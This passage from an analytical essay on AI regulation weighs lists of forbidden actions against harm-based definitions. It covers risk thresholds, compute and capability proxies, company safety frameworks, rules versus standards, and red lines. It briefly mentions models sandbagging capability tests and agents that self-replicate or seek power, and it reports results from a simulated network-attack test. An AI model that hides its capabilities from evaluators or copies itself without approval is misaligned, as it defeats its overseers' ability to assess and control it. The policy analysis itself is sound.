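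For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to count only the increase in risk that AI causes. They want to measure that increase in absolute terms, because five percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than five percent more deaths from sharks. The size of the increase depends on the baseline. If the baseline includes competitors' models, or even models that competitors are expected to release, every company can justify reckless behavior by saying that the others will behave the same way. For example, if two companies each offer a model that would help criminals attack a bank, each can say that the criminals would otherwise have used the other's model.

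Some companies have written this reasoning into their rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies that let the companies judge their safeguards relative to what competitors do. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026.

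A definition based on consequences also needs a limit on how indirectly a system can cause a harm. For example, if the waterworks agent raises prices and some households stop paying, it is unclear whether the agent has deprived them of water. Koessler and colleagues describe one option, which is to count only first-order effects. That would include harm to users and harm by criminals who use a model, but not the hardship of workers whom AI replaces. They concede that the distinction is not always clear.

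The word "foreseeably" creates a different problem, because what people can foresee depends on what they have investigated. If Clause B depended on what the operator actually knew, an operator who never worked out how long the chlorine would last could cancel the order without approval, while a more careful one would have to ask for it. The usual answer is to ask what a competent person in the operator's place could have foreseen. That works for chlorine, since any water engineer can calculate when a tank will run dry. It works less well for a new AI model, because the developer may be the only party able to run the relevant tests. The developer can then avoid creating evidence against itself by not testing for a danger, and argue that nobody could have foreseen it. A separate duty to investigate removes the advantage of not testing, provided it applies even when nobody suspects harm.

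### Can a ban on an outcome apply before the outcome?

Some campaigners want governments to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some of their proposals define it as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. Katalina Hernández, a lawyer, argues in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025) that this definition defeats the purpose of a ban, which has to work before the harm occurs. If only the final outcome defines what is banned, the rule can't apply until that outcome has happened, and by then nobody would be left to enforce it.

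Hernández would ban the precursors that make the outcome possible. She points out that nuclear treaties work with measurable things rather than banning "whatever weapons might end humanity". Her examples are explosive tests of any yield, 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. (The plutonium and uranium figures are in fact yardsticks for inspectors, and a state may lawfully hold more under inspection.) The version of her essay on the forum LessWrong suggests some counterparts for AI, purely as illustrations: the ability to replicate without human help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive systematically.

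Her essay responds to a more relaxed view, set out in *What could a policy banning AGI look like* by TsviBT, a LessWrong user who claims no expertise in policy. TsviBT doubts that the difficulty of defining AGI rules out a ban, since courts already decide things that nobody can observe directly. To convict someone of murder, for example, they have to find that the killer intended to kill and didn't reasonably believe that their own life was in danger. TsviBT also thinks a ban could be useful even if people could evade it, because researchers generally want to publish their work and have society regard it as good.

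Hernández replies that ordinary law can tolerate fuzzy definitions because society survives the mistakes. If a court confuses murder with manslaughter, that is tragic for the people involved, but the legal system continues to function. Many ordinary crimes also carry prison sentences, which discourage people from coming close to breaking the law. She expects an AGI ban to be a product safety law, enforced with fines that companies can treat as a business cost. Her rough guess is that multinationals already get away with perhaps 80 percent of what tax law tries to prevent, and an AGI ban that companies avoided to the same degree would be useless.

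The point about mistakes is strong, but precision doesn't prevent them. A precise limit set in the wrong place lets the same dangerous system through every time. One reader of the essay proposed three precise limits for a training ban: more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute, or an expected score above 86 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The reader admitted that these limits might be far too strict, or too lenient if better methods one day let people train a superhuman system on a desktop computer.

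Her point about fines is an argument for heavier penalties, which a legislature could attach to a fuzzy definition as well as to a precise one, though companies might then lack fair notice of what is prohibited. Another reader, who works in Tokyo, reported that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps its lines ambiguous and punishes companies for violating the spirit of the law. It publishes answers to companies' questions, but doesn't consider itself bound by them if somebody exploits a loophole in bad faith. This is one person's impression, but it describes a working system in which uncertainty makes companies stay well away from the lines.

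Some of the dispute is about slogans rather than law. In *Most "AGI ban" proposals define AGI by outcome*, a discussion of Hernández's argument, one participant recalls that campaigners promoted a US law as a ban on assault rifles, while its text defined a large magazine as one holding more than 10 rounds. A campaign to ban AGI can also leave such details to the drafters. Hernández doesn't object to campaigns about extinction, but she warns that policymakers without a better definition will pick whatever is easiest to measure, probably training compute.

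### Risk of harm instead of harm

A scope definition can apply before any harm occurs if it refers to the risk of harm, as Clause B does with "could foreseeably". The wording Hernández criticises also does this, since it says "could lead to human extinction", and a system can have that property while everyone is still alive. Her criticism is right about a definition that applies only once the outcome has happened.

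One of her own examples, European data protection law, works this way. Authorities can fine a company for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in, and "adequate" is not a precise standard. Another of her examples, strict liability for defective products, supports her argument less. Manufacturers must pay regardless of how careful they were, but only after a product has injured somebody or damaged something.

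Older industries routinely define limits by risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK, a nuclear plant is unacceptable if its yearly risk of killing a member of the public is above one in 10,000, and broadly acceptable if the risk is below one in a million. Inspectors can check a design against these limits before it causes any deaths.

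The objection therefore becomes one about evidence. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that evidence of risk consists of scenarios that trace each causal step from the source of danger to the harm, and estimates of each scenario's likelihood and severity. Both are needed, because decisions about trade-offs require the estimates, and estimates made without scenarios may leave out whole routes to harm.

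Suppose the town rewrote Clause B to cover any action with more than a 1 in 200 chance of causing the loss of water. Cancelling the chlorine order leads to unsafe water only if three things go wrong: nobody notices before the stock runs out (a 1 in 10 chance, say), no other supplier can deliver in time (1 in 5), and the emergency connection to the next town's supply fails (1 in 20). Multiplying the three gives 1 in 1,000, so the agent needn't ask for approval. But a storm that blocks the roads may also damage the connection. If the connection fails half the time when suppliers can't deliver, the chance rises to 1 in 100 and the agent must ask. An analyst could easily miss the link between these two failures, and Touzet and colleagues report that the literature on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such links.

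The town can look up how often suppliers fail to deliver, but advanced AI has few past incidents to learn from. Koessler and colleagues add that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about hostile groups and society's weak points. Even a familiar harm is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. When they applied the same method to biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise find no stable scientific consensus in this field.

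Uncertain estimates are also easy to manipulate. If a company may release its model only when the estimated risk is below a limit, it has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes a low estimate look plausible. As one countermeasure, Koessler and colleagues describe giving each step of a scenario to a different assessor. At the waterworks, one person would estimate the chance that suppliers fail and another the chance that the connection fails, so neither could easily manipulate the final result.

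When numerical estimates would be too uncertain, Caputo and colleagues recommend classifying systems by a representative set of harmful scenarios or, if that also fails, by capabilities. This is a sensible fallback, but it relies on a list again, and lists have gaps. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events that must never happen. A waterworks could do the same by estimating the risk of most actions and forbidding the agent from ever disabling the manual controls.

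### Proxies and ways around them

If nobody can estimate the risk well enough, a drafter can use a proxy. Common proxies in discussions of AI are training compute, capability test results, and autonomy, meaning how much a system can do without a person's approval.

Compute is the easiest measure to apply because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶. Koessler and colleagues rank the measures by how close they are to harm. Compute is a very imperfect proxy because it only indicates what a model can probably do. Capabilities are a better proxy, but the danger also depends on who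 uses the model and how well society has prepared. Risk is the right quantity to use in principle, but it is the hardest to measure.

Every proxy also allows the kind of bypass that a consequence-based scope was supposed to prevent. Like a list with a single entry, it excludes anything below its threshold, however dangerous. Developers then have a reason to lower the measured number without reducing the danger. Hernández calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it.

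How easily they can do so depends on how closely the proxy is tied to the harm. Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, so a state that stays below the limit is less able to build one. Compute is much less closely tied to harm. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, a system that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years. That would put it below the European threshold even if its developer had no intention of evading the rule.

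Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, but the result depends on how much effort the tester puts in. One test that Anterola and colleagues discuss is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The success rate rises with the budget and was still rising at 100 million tokens. A model that always fails at that budget might succeed with a larger one, so a developer that wants a low score can stop early. Anterola and colleagues would therefore fix the budget, the test set-up and the number of attempts in advance. The number of attempts matters because 2 successes in 10 are compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent.

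Caputo and colleagues point out that even a test run honestly gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because the model may be able to do more than testers get it to do. A model might also hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

An AI system's autonomy depends partly on the model and partly on where it is used. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at the system's deployment context, the resources it can reach and its permissions. For the waterworks, a rule might cover any agent that can place or cancel orders without a person's approval. An operator can check that in minutes, but a company could escape the rule by employing someone to click "approve" on every request.

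Koessler and colleagues argue that compute should serve only as a first filter to select models for closer examination, while capability thresholds should trigger safety measures and risk estimates should help set those thresholds. A duty to test every model above a certain size also covers developers who have avoided finding out whether their models are dangerous. Smaller models are not tested, so the filter must be set low enough to include any that might be dangerous.

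### How companies define the risk they accept

Since 2023, several leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and respond to severe risks from their models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that these frameworks describe similar methods but differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds.

Most AI developers' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. A risk threshold limits how likely a given amount of harm may be. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyber risk is a capability threshold, and covers, for example, a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to a consequence-based scope, because it requires enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola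 and colleagues note that the same model can meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's. When GPT-5.5 reached OpenAI's threshold in April 2026, OpenAI added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the simulated attack but triggered nothing in Anthropic's framework, which had no cyber threshold that month.

A capability threshold can also cover more than its author intended. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that many existing models would already give the "significant help" described in its upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons, if that threshold were read literally. It thought the literal reading did not fit the danger it had in mind well, and said it would probably revise the wording. It also said the lower threshold was too under-specified to tell with confidence whether a model had crossed it.

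The most detailed comparison of these documents is by Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with 0 for a framework that didn't mention the matter. One or two researchers gave the first scores, others reviewed them for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

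Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept.

| Company | Score on risk tolerance | What its framework provided |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 22% | Catastrophic outcomes to prevent in each area of risk, without probabilities |
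| OpenAI | 16% | Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, without a probability |
| xAI | 13% | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, with no tolerance for loss of control |
| The other nine | Below 10% | In Google DeepMind's case, a "heightened risk of severe harm" that it didn't define |

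No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI's definition specifies the size of the harm, but not whether the company would accept a 1 in 10 or a 1 in a million chance of it. Most companies also set their capability thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. None committed to a process for discovering unknown kinds of risk, so the frameworks do little to counter the advantage a company gains from not knowing about a risk.

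Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks promised, and a company may do more or less than that in practice. They deliberately chose a demanding standard, and the boundaries between scores involve judgement. They assessed the Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI had also helped one of the twelve companies, G42, to write its framework. These limits do little to weaken the finding about probability, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

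A company that writes its own scope definition can also change it. xAI's draft framework of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained the draft's thresholds. Stelling and colleagues say that, without a published explanation, outsiders can't easily tell whether such a change corrects a badly chosen threshold or weakens a commitment.

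## Legal certainty, fair notice and the cost of rules

Clause A, the waterworks clause that lists three actions, is easier to apply than Clause B, which is defined by harm. Two inspectors who read the same log will nearly always agree on whether Clause A applied. A list can therefore be worth having even if it has known gaps. Whether it is depends largely on how much difficulty the uncertainty of a harm-based clause causes, and for whom.

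### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a requirement a rule if the drafter fixes its content before anybody acts, and a standard if the drafter leaves part of its content to be decided case by case. "Drive no faster than 60" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. Writers on regulation often call a very general standard a principle. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives "AI systems should be safe and secure" as an example of a principle, and a duty to test models by a set protocol as an example of a rule.

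This distinction differs from the one between scenarios and consequences. A clause about actions can be a standard, such as "the agent must not operate valves carelessly", and a clause about results can be a rule, such as "the agent needs approval for any action that brings the pressure in the mains below 2 bar". Clause B combines the two, since its figures of 10,000 people and 24 hours are fixed but "could foreseeably" is a standard. In practice the two distinctions often coincide because an action is usually easier to specify in advance than a harm, so most arguments for rules are also arguments for lists.

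Most of the literature on rules and standards is about duties rather than scope. Vagueness is probably worse in a scope definition than in a duty, because a company that doesn't realise a law might apply to it has no reason to ask the regulator about it. A company with a vague duty to keep its models "secure" at least knows that it has to do something and can ask what.

### When a rule is worth its price

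*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the two by cost. Rules usually cost more to create because the drafter has to work out the answers beforehand. Standards cost more to use because everyone who wants to obey them, and every judge who later applies them, has to interpret them.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to write and 1 to apply in each case, while a standard costs 20 to write and 5 to apply in each case. For *n* cases, the rule costs 100 + *n* and the standard costs 20 + 5*n*. The totals are equal at 20 cases, and above that the rule is cheaper.

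| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 25 |
| 20 | 120 | 120 |
| 100 | 200 | 520 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5,020 |

*n* is the number of times somebody has to work out whether the clause applies, and it can be large even if no catastrophe ever happens. The rarity of catastrophes therefore doesn't by itself favour a standard. If the waterworks agent takes 1,000 actions a month, somebody has to check each of them against Clause B, so a harm-based definition that applies before the harm occurs can take a great deal of work to apply.

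A standard becomes more attractive when the same harm can happen in many different ways. If the town could lose its water in ten different ways, and each needed its own rule at a cost of 100, drafting the rules would cost 1,000 instead of 100, and they would be cheaper than the standard only above 245 cases. The drafters would also have to know all ten ways, which is difficult when writing lists for general-purpose AI.

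When the harm is catastrophic, the choice between a rule and a standard depends almost entirely on which prevents more harm, because the costs of drafting and legal advice are small by comparison. Suppose a failure would cost 100,000 and only one case will ever arise. The standard saves 76, but a rule that reduced the chance of failure by more than about 1 in 1,300 would be worth the extra money. A more expensive standard would also be worth it if it reduced the chance of failure enough by covering a route the rule's drafters missed.

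Kaplow's second argument for rules is that people are more likely to comply with a law when they can easily find out what it requires than when they face a standard whose content emerges only after they have acted. Ordinary standards get clearer as courts decide cases, so a driver today benefits from a century of judgments about reasonable driving. But courts may not interpret a standard about catastrophes until after the first catastrophe. A regulator can remedy this by interpreting the standard in advance, but that takes much of the work of writing a rule.

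Kaplow also separates when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A rule can be long and intricate, and a standard can require a judge to consider only one or two factors. Comparing the crudest possible list with the wisest possible judge is therefore a mistake. A good list of 50 entries may fit its purpose better than a standard applied by an inspector who has only an hour.

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner weighed the costs of drafting, enforcement and litigation along with the harmful conduct that a law fails to deter and the useful conduct that it discourages. At first, greater precision reduces both problems with conduct, because it makes punishment more likely for the guilty and less likely for the innocent. Eventually, anticipating one more situation takes more effort than it is worth.

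### Precision and fit

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), Colin Diver argued that a rule should use words with a settled meaning, apply to concrete cases without excessive effort, and fit the policy behind it. He used the retirement of airline pilots to show how these qualities can conflict. A ban on flying after the age of 60 is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds healthy pilots and lets some unhealthy younger ones fly. A ban on pilots who pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident" fits the purpose, but nobody knows in advance which pilots it grounds. Tables that combine age with medical measurements may fit better than the age limit, but they are laborious to use.

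In *Principles based regulation*, Black (2007) applies a similar division to a stockbroker's duty to carry out customers' orders promptly. Her ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

| Form | Example | Ease of use | Fit with purpose | Certainty | Scope for creative compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-line rule | Carry out all orders for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day | High | Low | High | High |
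| Principle | Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly | Depends | High | Depends | Low |
| Detailed rule | Carry out customers' orders within one business day, subject to a set of definitions and exceptions | Low | High | High | High |

A broker can escape the bright-line rule by bundling small orders into one large one. The detailed rule fits better if the drafter chose the right criteria, but its list of conditions also leaves gaps. If the council kept adding entries, Clause A would move from the first row towards the third and become harder to apply, but it would never be complete.

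The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer regards an imperfect fit between a rule and its purpose as part of what makes it a rule. His book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) gives the example of a restaurant that puts up a sign forbidding dogs to protect its customers from nuisance. The sign keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but not a noisy child. If the waiters ignored the sign whenever it failed to serve its purpose, they would in effect be applying only the purpose, "no nuisances". Having a rule therefore means accepting some results that one would reject if deciding case by case.

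There are reasons other than certainty to accept them. Schauer's *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991) describes the usual arguments from certainty and predictability as often overstated, and concentrates on how rules allocate power. For AI this may be the better argument. A council that writes "stops a pump" makes the decision itself, while "could foreseeably" leaves the first decision to the operator, or to the agent if nobody else is watching. A council that distrusts an agent's judgement about danger therefore has a reason to prefer the list, even if it expects the list to be wrong more often in ordinary conditions.

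### Fair notice and vagueness

Certainty is also a matter of fairness. In the United States, the Constitution's due process clauses require criminal laws to give fair notice. Under the vagueness doctrine, courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what conduct it punishes, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please.

In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance whose long list of vagrants included "rogues and vagabonds", "habitual loafers" and people strolling about without a lawful purpose. A list gives no notice if its entries are vague. General clauses run the same risk, and in *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Court struck down a residual clause as too vague.

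The doctrine threatens AI safety law less than these cases suggest. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that business regulation faces a less strict test because companies can be expected to consult the law before they act and may be able to ask officials to clarify it. Courts also tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. Clause B would probably survive as a civil duty on a waterworks, but it would be more vulnerable to challenge if the council made violations by operators punishable by prison.

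A regulator can violate fair notice without changing the text of a law. The US Federal Communications Commission tightened its policy on isolated swear words and brief nudity on television, then applied it to programmes broadcast before the change. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set the decisions aside because the broadcasters could not have known that the stricter policy would apply to them. A regulator would face the same objection if, after an accident, it interpreted "systemic risk" or "severe harm" more strictly and applied that interpretation to earlier conduct.

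European courts treat legal certainty as a general principle of law. The comparative lawyer James Maxeiner contrasts this with the United States, where he finds people resigned to a high level of legal indeterminacy. An AI company that operates in both places may therefore encounter the same objection to vague wording, framed as a matter of due process in the United States and of legal certainty in Europe.

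Better drafting can remove only some of the uncertainty about a rule. *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design* separates uncertainty about what the law is, what the facts are, and how the law applies to those facts. At the waterworks, an operator may not know what "foreseeably" means, how much chlorine is left in the tank, or whether a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the supply counts as foreseeable. The council could answer the first and third questions by replacing the word with a probability, but the operator would still have to measure the tank and estimate the chance. Muchmore concludes that legal uncertainty is less of a problem than people usually think, because factual uncertainty is everywhere anyway.

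### Too much caution, or too little

How a company responds to an unclear duty depends on the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. Suppose a developer expects to earn $2 million from a new feature and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the regulator will treat it as a breach and impose a $30 million fine. The expected fine is $3 million, so the developer drops a feature that is probably legal. If the fine were $10 million, the expected fine would be $1 million and the developer would release the feature.

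Black reports that firms regulated by principles worry more about getting compliance wrong and are less likely to attempt creative compliance, but that they may also become too conservative. Whether that caution is desirable depends on what the law is for. It is mostly wasteful when the harm is a delayed stock order, but a legislature may welcome it when the harm is a city without water. Even then, caution can reduce safety, because an operator who fears any change to the agent may put off a repair that would have made the water supply safer.

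Legal uncertainty can hurt small operators most, because a large company can afford lawyers to interpret the law and can survive a lost case. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) describes how the meaning of principles emerges from repeated conversations between regulators, firms and their advisers, in which consumers rarely take part. A firm with a permanent office near the regulator can shape that meaning before a small operator, such as a town waterworks, learns of it.

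Some evidence points the other way. McBarnet's bankers profited from precise thresholds, and Black cites accounting studies in which managers turned to lawyers and other experts less often under principles than under detailed rules. Expensive advice helps firms find gaps in rules and defend their readings of standards. But somebody who only wants to comply can usually apply a short, clear list without buying advice.

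Detailed rules can strengthen the people who argue for caution inside a company. A compliance officer can end a discussion by pointing to a specific prohibition, without having to debate what a principle means. Black makes the same point about regulators who face firms that are both ill-informed and ill-intentioned.

### When more rules mean less certainty

When John and Valerie Braithwaite began comparing nursing home regulation in several countries, they believed that inspectors would enforce precise rules more consistently than vague ones, and they were embarrassed by the standards in their own country, Australia. Since 1987, Australia had used 31 broad standards, including that homes should provide a "homelike environment" and that staff should respect residents' dignity. In the United States, most inspectors checked compliance with more than a thousand federal and state regulations.

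*The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995) reports a test of the Australian standards in about 50 homes. An experienced nurse inspected each home at the same time as the government team, and the two sides did not discuss their views until both had rated the home on every standard. The correlation between their total scores was 0.93. On the standard for a homelike environment, they gave identical ratings in 88 percent of homes, and in 94 percent after comparing notes.

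American studies found much less agreement. In Tennessee, two teams inspected 21 homes a day apart, and the second team cited 25 percent of the regulations the first cited. In an earlier comparison of state and federal inspections of 20 homes, the inspectors agreed on 8 percent of 437 deficiencies. The highest American figure was 58 percent, from 13 homes that two teams visited at the same time.

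These figures are not directly comparable. Some of the American teams visited on different days. The Australian percentages also include cases in which both sides found nothing wrong, while the American ones count only the problems that somebody cited, which is a harder test. Braithwaite and Braithwaite partly answer this last objection, since on 12 of the 31 Australian standards fewer than half the homes passed, so the agreement didn't come only from everybody ticking "met". The size of the gap is uncertain, but their observations of more than 100 inspections explain why there would be one.

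No inspector can keep a thousand regulations in mind. The American inspectors used a small share of them repeatedly and forgot others entirely. Nurses found mostly nursing problems, and dieticians found mostly dietary ones. Inspectors often decided first that something was wrong and then searched for a regulation to cite. Their choice of regulation mattered because citing one might create a repeat violation, while citing another had no real consequences. Legislators had written more rules to limit the inspectors' discretion, but the additional rules gave inspectors more options to choose from.

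Precise laws can be enforced selectively, just as vague ones can. Police who ignore drivers doing 65 in a 60 zone, except when they want to stop a particular driver, are enforcing a precise rule selectively. A list of three actions doesn't have this problem, but a list that has grown by one entry after every bypass may well develop it. A regulator for general-purpose AI would be under constant pressure to add entries.

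The Australian result also depended on how the standards were developed and applied. Consumer groups, unions, the industry and governments had negotiated them, and 93 percent of the homes' directors of nursing had taken a course on them. Inspectors had to justify their rating on each standard to the home's management. Without that shared training, broad wording could easily have produced the chaos everybody had predicted. The study tested consistency only within each of two states, and the Braithwaites suspected serious inconsistencies between states.

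John Braithwaite later developed the argument for tax law in *Making tax law more certain*. He accepts that rules give certainty in simple, stable fields. In complex, changing ones, he would make general principles binding, including one against avoidance, and use sets of rules only to illustrate how the principles apply to common transactions. If a rule conflicts with a principle, the principle applies. A tax adviser who finds a gap between two rules then gains nothing, and honest taxpayers with ordinary affairs can still follow the rules.

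A taxpayer could follow an example exactly and still break the law, which is the obvious objection to Braithwaite's scheme. Braithwaite also foresees that judges might return to their habit of giving priority to rules, so the scheme needs judges, practitioners and the public to share an understanding of the principles. That understanding would be hard to build for frontier AI, because experts disagree about which risks are real. But conduct in the field is very complex and changeable, so it fits the conditions of Braithwaite's argument well.

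### Principles-based regulation and its failures

The largest experiment with principles took place in British finance. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator of the City of London, had eleven general Principles for Businesses, and from about 2006 it relied on them more heavily. One required firms to treat customers fairly. Black describes how the FSA used it, without writing any new rules, to change firms' approach to product design, an area regulators had largely ignored.

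In 1999 the FSA told investment banks that it expected few cases based on a principle alone. In 2006 its chief executive announced that this was no longer its position. The practical meaning of the principles had changed while their text stayed the same, which shows both how adaptable principles are and why firms complained.

Black distinguishes certainty from predictability, which such complaints tend to confuse. A provision is certain when everyone who applies it agrees on what it means, and predictable when people know how the regulator will respond. A firm can tolerate an uncertain principle if it knows that the regulator will accept an honest, reasonable interpretation. Even technical terms can be certain among people with the same training, as "consideration" is among contract lawyers, though hardly anyone else knows its legal meaning.

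Principles can help to build trust between a regulator and firms, but they don't work unless some trust already exists. Black (2008) calls this the ultimate paradox in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*. If the regulator punishes every small error, firms will also demand detailed guidance to protect themselves, and the principles will turn back into rules. Even with its principles-based approach, the FSA had a handbook of several thousand pages.

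After the financial crisis of 2008, critics blamed principles-based regulation for trusting banks to behave responsibly, and the FSA dropped the label in favour of "outcome based regulation". Black notes that detailed rules didn't do particularly well in the crisis either, so the crisis is weak evidence that a longer rulebook would have prevented it. It is better evidence against letting companies interpret a principle when they profit from interpreting it leniently.

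Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, objects to labeling regulatory systems "rules-based" or "principles-based", since no complex system consists purely of either. Black largely agrees that the two should be used together. Rules settle the common questions, and principles stop people from exploiting the gaps between the rules.

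Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin mostly with principles for frontier AI, closely monitor how developers apply them, urgently build up the regulator's expertise, and probably move towards rules as safety practices mature. Two of their seven stated assumptions are that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with uncertainty. The second is reasonable for a handful of rich companies, but much less so for the many smaller organisations that deploy their models. The plan also needs a regulator that can monitor developers closely from the start, an ability the FSA's critics found lacking.

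### Specific bans and clear red lines for AI

Calls for lists came early in the debate on the EU AI Act. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (Glauner, 2022) sets out evidence that the German computer scientist Patrick Glauner gave to French and German parliamentarians in May 2021. He argued that the draft's prohibitions were so broad that nobody could be sure what they covered, and that defining specific prohibited use cases would work much better. He thought the first ban might cover a search engine with an unrepresentative database. That reading was strained, because the ban applied only to subliminal techniques that distort a person's behaviour and are likely to cause harm.

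Glauner got part of what he wanted. The final Act of 2024 kept a broadly worded ban on harmful manipulation but added several narrow ones, such as a ban on indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases. In February 2025 the Commission published long guidelines with examples of what the prohibitions do and don't cover.

He also warned that heavy regulation would favour large American and Chinese companies because they can pay for compliance, fines and long trials. He believed EU data protection law had had the same effect. This argument is about the burden of regulation in general, and it applies to vague wording only as far as vagueness adds to legal costs.

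People who want stricter rules for AI also ask for clarity. AI red lines are proposed bans on AI uses or behaviours that their supporters consider unacceptable. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes three tests: the banned behaviour should be "well-defined and measurable", it should be obviously unacceptable, and the ban should apply everywhere and at all times. The group discusses nine candidates, including self-replication, breaking into computer systems and advising on weapons of mass destruction. It stresses that red lines are not meant to cover every undesirable behaviour.

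Some of the nine entries fail the group's own tests. For example, whether advice on weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends, so the same paragraph about chemistry might be useless to one person and decisive for another. Somebody therefore has to decide case by case what that entry covers, even though it is on a list.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, proposes a way to make such entries more precise. Policymakers would define some behaviour that is definitely acceptable and some that definitely isn't, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Developers would have to prove in advance that their systems will behave acceptably. The article treats "power-seeking" as a hard case and self-replication without human approval as a comparatively easy one, because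 self-replication involves identifiable actions.

The article's tentative definition of power-seeking is an action that leaves a system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. A waterworks agent's purchase of a second pump might meet this definition. The article's alternative is to clarify the definition with a list of special cases, which could leave gaps if people treated the list as complete. It is also unclear whether a user's permission to "use helpers" covers self-replication, such as when an agent starts ten copies of itself to finish a task faster.

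A clarity test therefore favours harms that are easy to specify, which may not be the worst ones. At a December 2025 meeting in London on red lines, 76 experts from 16 countries ran into this problem with large-scale manipulation, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*. They found it hard to define what counts as "material" or to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. Several participants feared that industry's demand for quantifiable evidence would prevent any action on such harms.

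The experts also noted that AI systems already help to improve other AI systems, so any limit on self-improvement would look arbitrary. This objection is weaker, because an arbitrary line can work if everybody knows where it is, as with a voting age of 18. An arbitrary line does damage when people can easily cross it without noticing, or when the real danger is on the permitted side. For manipulation, the experts suggested studies that compare what people can do alone, what they can do with AI help, and what the AI can do by itself. These studies could measure the difference, but somebody would still have to decide how large a difference is material.

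## Lists and general definitions in drug and chemical weapons control

Governments have long used both lists and general definitions to control dangerous chemicals. Most drug laws began as lists of named substances and became broader as sellers found unlisted substitutes. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, began with a general ban on using toxic chemicals as weapons. It also has lists, but these only determine which chemicals governments must routinely declare and open to inspection.

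### Bans on named drugs

The UK's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 is a typical list. It sorts named drugs into Classes A, B and C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. A chemist who made an unlisted drug with a similar effect could sell it openly, and British shops used to stock these "legal highs", which officials call new psychoactive substances.

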